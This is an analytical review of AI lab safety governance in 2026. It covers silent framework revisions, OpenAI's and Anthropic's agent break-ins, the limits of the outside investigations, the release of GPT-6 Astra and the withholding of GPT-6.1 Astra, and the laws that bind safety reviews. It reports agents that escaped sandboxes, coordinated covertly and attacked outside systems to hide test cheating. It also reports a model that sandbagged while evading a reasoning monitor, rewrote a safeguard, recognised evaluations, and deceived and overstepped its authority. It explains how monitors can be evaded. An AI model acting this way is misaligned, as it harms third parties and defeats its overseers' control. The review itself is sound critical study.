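To find a broken promise, outsiders must compare the company's conduct with its policy, which usually requires access to internal records. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of this kind about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. Outsiders can find a weakened promise by comparing two public documents, as Zhu did. An auditor who reads only the current policy will miss the weakening and may correctly report that the company complied with everything.

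Revisions are often justified. Anthropic's original testing schedule seemed to reward speed over quality, and a company that could never correct its policy would be reluctant to promise anything precise. Timing helps to distinguish a correction from an attempt to avoid the rule. A company that loosens a rule when no model is close to breaking it has most likely learned something, but if a model is nearly ready and the safeguards are not, the rule was probably about to constrain the company.

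Anthropic's procedure gives little protection against that second kind of revision. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decisions the policy is meant to restrain, propose the changes. The board approves them after consulting the trustees. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect, so employees and the public could get no advance notice that a rule is being removed.

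A waiting period would help. Anthropic could publish any change that weakens a commitment 90 days before it takes effect, and keep the old rule for every model already in training. Changes that strengthen a commitment could apply immediately. The company would sometimes have to keep a clumsy rule for three more months, but nobody could release a finished model by rewriting the policy that blocked it.

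## Reviews of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that can run code and use other tools by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's real systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. A safety review before release would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had escaped its tests and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

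OpenAI investigated its own case and invited in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic published its own accounts in July and August.

### The warnings before July

OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI's staff worked from the company's own records, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked their key findings. CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, which is normal after a break-in. But the lawyers' job is to protect the company, and that can conflict with explaining why its staff missed something.

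They had missed a good deal. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the warnings began weeks earlier.

| Date | Warning | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In July, the leaders handling security incidents still did not know how significant this was |
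| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found signs that they had taken control of it | Security staff took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
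| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The decision on 27 June is the most troubling. The responders already knew that agents were using an unapproved message board, yet eight days later the leaders handling the next incident did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI reported the advice to let the test continue but gave no reason for it.

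Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a deadline or a budget influenced the on-call staff. A likelier explanation is that an alarm during a hacking test looks like a sign that the test is working. The agents were supposed to attack something, so responders had to notice that the target was wrong. NASA's engineers had a similar problem with foam strikes, which looked routine because the shuttle had survived so many.

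OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differed in how much they conceded. The technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used "should" instead of "could" and acknowledged that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated warnings had contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this failure rather than with the agents' ingenuity.

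The technical report focuses on technical lessons. OpenAI said it was reviewing its handling of such warnings separately, so the report leaves out much of the explanation most needed to prevent a repeat. Readers still cannot tell who received the observation in May, or whether the on-call staff in June had the authority to stop the test.

OpenAI promised to define which warnings staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart, but it gave no deadlines. These are the right subjects to address, and by promising to clarify who can stop a run, OpenAI admitted that this had not been clear enough.

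Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact instructions the company had given the agents. She found the report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, had published a month earlier.

### Why the monitors were off

OpenAI had two kinds of monitoring. Security tools monitored its networks and raised the alerts in June and July. A separate system checked the models' written reasoning and actions for signs that a model was cheating or getting around its restrictions. This second system was better suited to the problem, but it did not run on the tests that led to the break-in.

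OpenAI had put its reasoning monitors on agents writing code for its staff and on many of its most advanced training runs, where it thought the danger was greatest. A test inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, seemed safer. The company had also turned off its customer safeguards, because a hacking test with them on would partly measure the safeguards.

Both decisions are defensible, but together they left the sandbox as the main safeguard, with no reasoning monitor to detect when it failed. Uber's test car had the same weakness in 2018, when separate decisions left one distracted operator as the main safeguard.

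OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing safeguards by giving a model the same hacking test with ChatGPT's usual tools and instructions. The model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about the product, but it also shows how differently the same model may behave in a laboratory, where OpenAI had fewer protections.

Cost pressure may have contributed to the gap, since monitoring everything uses a lot of computing power, but OpenAI attributed the gap to its judgement of the risk. The agents first contacted each other during training runs in May, when OpenAI was already monitoring some training runs. An auditor should ask whether OpenAI was monitoring the runs in which the contact occurred, because a monitor that missed the contact needs a different repair from one that was off.

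### What the outside investigators were allowed to ask

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen.

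| | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Main period covered | April to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Access | OpenAI's own systems, records and staff | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Organisational causes | Poor escalation of early warnings, and monitoring that did not cover these tests | Outside the agreed scope |
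| Control over the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

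Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected the usual explanation for the attack. OpenAI's technical report described the agents as trying to find or steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could hide their cheating. (OpenAI's shorter summary describes both motives.) The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

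The investigators got better access by persisting. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted how incomplete these were, OpenAI invited them back and provided nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. A report based only on the first batch would have been much weaker.

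The investigators say they could not read all the material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of it. They also report that Sol made mistakes they did not catch for some time. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have.

The investigators also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff knew a painful investigation might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again. They wrote that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Even unpaid investigators therefore have something to lose when the company decides whether to invite them back, though this does not make their findings wrong.

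The National Transportation Safety Board did not have that concern when it investigated Uber. It could follow the evidence from the car's software up to the company's management, though the investigation took 20 months. According to The Decoder, METR itself has argued that a full investigation of an AI incident should cover root causes in training and whether the planned remedies would address them, and accepted that this could take weeks or months. A quick investigation of the agents was a sensible first step. OpenAI could commission a second investigation, on the same terms of access, into its own decisions from May to July.

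Anthropic's accounts are harder to compare with these. The company traced its breaches to misconfigured tests, some dating back to April, but that only begins to explain what went wrong in the organisation. Someone other than the person who chose the settings should have checked that the tests could not reach a real company's systems. A useful review would establish whether Anthropic had assigned that check to anyone and, if so, why it failed more than once.

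### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the break-in.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold, while staff used smaller runs to look for misbehaviour and test the new safeguards.

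The pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI said it "did not halt all research," though a spokesperson told Fortune that it had contributed to a delay of some weeks in releasing Astra.

It is unclear whether the break-in caused the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." It had also found that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI would have acted in much the same way that August whether it was honouring that commitment or reacting to public embarrassment. The episode is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI will accept a short delay, but poor evidence about which reason would be enough on its own.

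Anthropic made similar changes. It said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned staff. These measures had a drawback too, since a company that halts a test loses the information the test would have provided.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a model in training briefly reached the live internet through a configuration error. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September, which fits better with an 11-day halt that ended on 1 October.

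During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training, and it barred live internet access when training its most advanced models.

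These weaknesses raise doubts about the August pause, when OpenAI also strengthened its research systems and had testers attack them. Either the August work missed the weaknesses or later changes introduced them. Attackers with more time or skill nearly always find something new, so a clean result was never likely, but the outcome is a good reason not to limit a pause to two weeks in advance. Barring internet access is a more robust change because it removes something the escaping agents were trying to get, and staff can check whether the rule is in force without predicting what an agent will try.

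### What the replay shows

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July break-in through its expanded monitoring system to test whether the system would have caught it. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours later.

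This test is worthwhile, and a company that skipped it would deserve criticism. It shows that the monitor can recognise this kind of behaviour in real records and could have done so early enough to matter. OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that a top-level alert is false, or else they must pause the activity. If staff had followed this rule, they would have stopped the agents with more than 29 hours to spare.

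But OpenAI's researchers already knew what the agents had done, and had used that knowledge to improve the monitor's ability to detect the same types of behaviour. A good result in the replay shows that the monitor can detect those types, but the next incident will involve different ones.

A replay of one incident also leaves out false alarms, so it would look equally impressive whether the monitor raised one false alarm a year or thousands. Suppose the company building Heron has 100,000 agent runs a day, and its monitor wrongly raises a top-level alarm on one run in 10,000. The staff would get ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If a real escape happens once a year, they would have to take all 3,651 alarms seriously to catch it.

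A replay also can't show how people will respond to an alert. OpenAI's security tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and staff let the test continue. The 30-minute rule is the best answer to that failure because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to do. The rule would have changed the June decision only if it also applied to alerts from ordinary security tools. OpenAI said it was still developing escalation rules for those alerts.

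The September incident is better evidence, since the monitor had to detect something new as it happened. It flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This tested the staff as well as the software, and both did well. But it is only one case, and a monitor that misses half of all escapes would have an even chance of catching the first one. The company is also least likely to hear about the escapes that the monitor misses.

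In October, the outside investigators METR and Redwood reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The replay assumes that the monitor receives a full record of the agents' actions, and the monitoring flaw could have made that assumption false.

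According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded from its September exercise that it had found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while also hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out ways out that take more effort, and a determined group of agents may be willing to make that effort, as 700 agents were in July.

OpenAI could run a harder test using the six additional incidents it disclosed in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It could tune a monitor on the Hugging Face records, then replay the six other incidents without letting the monitor's developers see them first. It could publish how many the monitor caught, along with the number of false alarms in an ordinary week. Six cases are too few to establish a precise success rate, but catching all six would be much stronger evidence that the monitor works than catching two.

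### How fast the findings got out

OpenAI was slow to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI realised that it was responsible. Once OpenAI knew, it acted quickly, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

The events of May took much longer to become public. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, but OpenAI did not describe this publicly until August. By late October, its wider review of past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI deserves some credit for going back through its records and reporting what it found, but many of those organisations had presumably gone some time without knowing there was anything to look for.

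The late disclosure of access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raises the same problem in a more sensitive setting. Hugging Face, a technology company, could detect an intruder and publish its own investigation. People enrolled in Medicare cannot check Medicare's computers, so they depend on the AI company and their government to tell them about a break-in.

A company that discloses a break-in late needs better monitoring if it was slow to discover the access, but a disclosure deadline if it knew early and spent weeks deciding what to say. Outsiders can tell which happened only if the company publishes the dates when the break-in occurred, when anyone on its staff first noticed it, when it told the affected organisation, and when it told the public.

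The disclosure deadline should run from when any employee first notices an incident, rather than from when senior leaders understand it. Otherwise a company with poor internal communication gets more time to disclose, and OpenAI's deadline for the events of late May might not have started running until July. The company should send the affected organisation a short first notice within perhaps 72 hours. The notice would sometimes be wrong and need correcting, but that is a small problem compared with leaving the organisation unaware that somebody else's agent has been inside its systems.

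## The release of GPT-6 Astra and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cyber capability. About six weeks earlier, it had learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 28 September, it said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

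### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra found

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

OpenAI's security experts tested the first ability by giving Astra the source code of a widely used browser and telling it to break in, with no hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. They asked Astra to attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a similar test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it defeated the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

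The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the stricter label, Critical. This counts in its favour, because a Critical model needs stronger safeguards even during development, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security had already caused "significant costs and delays" to the company's research.

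OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test that gives a model an extremely hard hacking task and places an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol, without customer safeguards and at its highest effort setting, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, a user asked for an urgent change, and Astra rewrote a safeguard so that it could try to deploy unreviewed code.

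The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got more worrying results when it gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went after outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. A clearer ban reduced this to 2 of 500 runs, so Astra's restraint depended heavily on whether the instructions mentioned the internet.

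AISI published a fuller report on 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began using Astra. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, AISI found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This conflicts with OpenAI's in-house comparison, though AISI and OpenAI used different tests.

### Better behaviour, weaker monitoring

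Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's, which makes Astra harder to monitor. In one OpenAI experiment, testers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this without being told to, the company would probably be "unable to catch it reliably."

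Monitors were much better at detecting sabotage when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In a test where Astra had to secretly disable monitoring or move protected files, a specialised monitor with the full record caught almost every attempt. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system sometimes failed to give such attempts the top priority rating, which alerts the security team.

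OpenAI defended the release by arguing that good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring an extra one, so a better-behaved model can be safe enough even if it is harder to monitor. This argument is weakened by the fact that the evidence of good behaviour came from tests, and Astra often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had three days with the model, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on the effort setting. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

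OpenAI tried to check for this in its coding simulation by removing the cases where either model had written that it might be in a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is mildly reassuring, but the check only works if a model says in writing when it suspects a test, and Astra writes down less than Sol does.

The restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra deal better with malicious users than with the model's own conduct. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities, and it refuses more requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI relied on the model's training to prevent unauthorised actions by Astra itself, and on a type of monitor that the company had just found easier to evade.

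The company wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it did not say what the limit was. Publishing a figure before the next model was ready would have made the promise much harder for the company to weaken.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the scope of what users had authorised and did not report its own work accurately enough. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authority without checking back.

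The two failings are worse together because a user can correct an agent that admits to overstepping, but will probably not notice the overstepping if the agent describes the work as routine.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer database, and the database rejects the agent's password. A lazy agent gives up at once, a good one asks for access, and an overeager one finds a colleague's password and uses it to finish the job. If engineers reward agents for finishing jobs, they may get fewer lazy agents and more overeager ones. GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on laziness, an improvement customers would have noticed and liked, so OpenAI was resisting pressure to release a better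 product as well as pressure to meet a deadline.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | In-house and outside tests of hacking ability, behaviour and monitoring | In-house tests that found deception and overstepping |
| Standard | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment |
| Who decided | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Jain explained the decision, but the press accounts do not identify who made it |
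| What the public got | A long system card on the day of release | A short statement naming the two failings, without scores |

Neither standard includes a number, so an outsider cannot work out how much worse than GPT-6 Astra GPT-6.1 Astra had to be to fail. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a decline in monitoring, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of a decline in behaviour. That is consistent with its view that behaviour matters most, but it could also have set the threshold after seeing the results.

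It is also unclear which rule GPT-6.1 Astra failed. The Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous capabilities, not honesty. But OpenAI requires protection against unauthorised actions for a model with Astra's hacking ability, and a tendency to overstep weakens that protection. OpenAI had also promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch, after its April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users. Whichever rule it applied, the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of OpenAI keeping that promise.

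### One day before the conference

OpenAI announced the decision on the eve of DevDay, its annual conference for software developers and a natural place to promote a new model. With GPT-4o in 2024, the company had kept its launch date and squeezed the tests into a week, but this time it gave up the date. Jackson pointed out that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, so the decision had a commercial cost.

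Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is decent evidence that OpenAI can resist pressure to demonstrate a new model, but the circumstances made the decision easier than usual. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny after the summer's break-ins, and only days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites. President Trump was due to meet the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, on the day of the conference. Releasing a model that had just failed tests of deception and overstepping would have seriously embarrassed the company if the results had leaked.

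OpenAI also had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so customers already had a strong new model. On the day of the conference, OpenAI updated that model's system card with safety information about "dots," always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The company also planned to keep GPT-6.1's base model for future versions, so it did not lose everything it had spent on training.

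The deadline was also less pressing than the timing suggests. OpenAI had planned the release for October, and neither Rai nor CBS News reported that the company had meant to show the model on stage. OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, which is easier than cancelling one due the next morning.

Jackson considered the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, but noted that investors had recently reacted badly to talk of danger, which makes a publicity stunt unlikely. The company's resolve would face a harder test if a model's results were borderline, the company had no substitute to sell, and reporters weren't asking about safety.

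On 18 November, seven weeks after the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI still listed the model among those it was holding back. It now said it withheld models "when we need more time," which leaves room for a later release if the model improves.

### Should OpenAI decide alone?

Jackson agreed with OpenAI's decision but thought the company should not have been the one to make it. A company earns more by having the best model on sale, and its competitors may not show the same restraint. He also distrusted OpenAI in particular because it had repeatedly failed to contain its agents and had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials about one incident. He wanted governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

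A reader replied that OpenAI had made the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it. The reader is partly right, because a company needs nobody's permission to withhold a product. Jackson's objection therefore applies much better to the release on 3 September. By then, government testers had seen GPT-6 Astra attack forbidden targets in simulation. They could report this to OpenAI, which published the finding, but the company's leaders decided whether to release the model.

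Giving a government that decision has drawbacks. Officials can be slow, and they may lack expertise or bow to political pressure. A narrower power would avoid much of this. An outside body could be allowed to delay a Critical model for a few weeks when its own tests contradict the company's, as AISI's partly did.

OpenAI has since accepted part of the argument about incentives. On 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards. Their first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which had become harder with GPT-6 Astra.

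### Safety cases and stage-by-stage reviews

At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer through alignment training, containment and monitoring. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was still working towards. In a safety case for the hypothetical model Heron, the team might claim that the model cannot reach the internet during training. The team would have to show why its evidence supports that claim, for example by explaining who had tried to break out, for how long and with what tools. A reviewer needs to know what the tests could have missed, so a list of passed tests would not be enough.

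According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend that developers measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level that blocks further work. The software that scores a model should not have access to its reasoning, since a model that loses points for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. Developers should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit afterwards. A limit on test recognition would have been especially relevant to GPT-6 Astra.

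OpenAI had not yet finished a framework to codify these practices. It also limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning, so they did not cover the decision to let staff or customers use a model. By 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had "introduced" safety cases. It could show how far this work had progressed by publishing a safety case, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The work of OpenAI's new outside assessors is meant to complement these cases, according to a statement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

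The November post described three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model. Once staff use it, the model can reach the wider internet and the company's code and Slack messages, so the model's own behaviour matters more. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

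This improves on a single review at release, which would not have covered the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### "May be reviewed"

OpenAI wrote in the same post that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the SAG and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the SAG makes recommendations that leaders can reject. The new wording does not guarantee that the SAG will see a decision.

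Suppose Heron's head of research decides in March that the model is ready for staff to use. Under a rule that the panel "must" review the decision, the panel reads the evidence before anyone gets access. If the panel only "may" review it, the head of research can go ahead without a review and still have followed the procedure, and will be most tempted to do so when the panel seems likely to object.

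The word "may" could innocently mean that only some decisions go to the panel. A company makes many small decisions about test versions of a model, and a panel that had to study each one would have no time for the important ones. The 2025 framework presumably still applies to the most dangerous models, and the SAG did make a recommendation on GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI would then need to say which decisions the SAG must review. It could require a review whenever a model at the High or Critical level moves to a new stage, and leave minor decisions to the teams. It should also say who conducts the other reviews, because "our determinations" in the post could mean those of an independent safety team or those of the people trying to meet the launch date.

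Such a rule would fit most naturally in the Preparedness Framework. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August that OpenAI was looking to update the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggested that the bigger test would be whether the next version made the summer's emergency safeguards permanent. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) released in May, is a separate document that explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

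The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework therefore still seems to be in force, and it predates the stage-by-stage reviews and the alignment test that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI could drop either without revising the framework, and anyone comparing successive versions, as Zhu did, would not see the change.

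## Laws and audits that bind internal safety reviews

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January 2026. These companies therefore have less freedom to drop a safety rule in their framework than one that exists only in a blog post, which they can drop at any time. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

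These laws place their heaviest duties on large developers of the most advanced models. In California, that means companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

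| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
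| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Someone must give the board assurance, with outside help "as appropriate" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Higher for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three states' laws use nearly the same definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's main addition is the annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect.

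### What the laws require of the four protections

SB 53 regulates pre-release safety reviews mostly by requiring companies to describe them. A large developer must explain in its framework how it considers test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI published GPT-4o's safety report three months after launch, and SB 53 would now prohibit such a delay for the risk assessment summary.

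The EU Code is stricter. Companies that sign it must set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance, and may go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that limit. The company also judges whether the model meets the limit, but a chief executive who released a model that had failed to meet it would be breaking a commitment to a regulator.

The law does least for panels of domain experts. The three states require companies to disclose how they use outsiders to assess their models, and the EU Code generally requires independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but none of the states requires a company to put a doctor or a child-safety specialist on a panel. SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It therefore would not have applied if OpenAI had ignored its well-being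 council's advice on erotic chats.

The states require companies to report incidents, but not to write a full review of them. A company in California must briefly describe what happened and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. It doesn't have to explain why its checkpoints missed the problem or what it will change. The EU Code does require a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed.

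Short reporting deadlines also help only if the event counts as an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. It can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, so the company could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report. The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits that case better.

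Only the EU Code directly addresses resources for safety staff. It requires boards to make sure that the people managing the risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code sets no minimum amounts, so a manager could still argue that a smaller team was enough.

SB 53 can indirectly make safety spending a fixed cost. If a company commits in its framework to monitoring every training run that uses tools, the law requires it to do so whatever the computing bill. But OpenAI announced its monitoring rule in August 2026, three months after publishing the framework it wrote for California and the EU. The legal duty to comply with the framework won't cover the rule unless OpenAI adds it.

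### Publishing a process and obeying a panel

The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large developer in California to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The law therefore holds a company to commitments that it mostly chooses itself.

Suppose the panel reviewing the hypothetical model Heron recommends against a release and the chief executive goes ahead anyway. The decision complies with the company's framework if the framework describes the panel as advisory, but if it forbids a release without the panel's approval, the decision breaks the law and could cost the company up to $1 million.

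This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the advisory version. SB 53 would give OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) real blocking authority if OpenAI wrote that authority into its framework. The company has instead reserved the right to reject the group's advice, which the law allows.

A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state removed that rule when it amended the act to follow California's approach.

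A company can also change its framework. California requires it to publish a materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. Companies that sign the EU Code must send updates to the EU's AI Office. Neither California nor the EU requires a list of every change, so the silent revisions that Zhu counted can continue.

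The public may not see the whole framework either, because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Companies must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. An investigator could later check whether a company had redacted real secrets or only embarrassing material.

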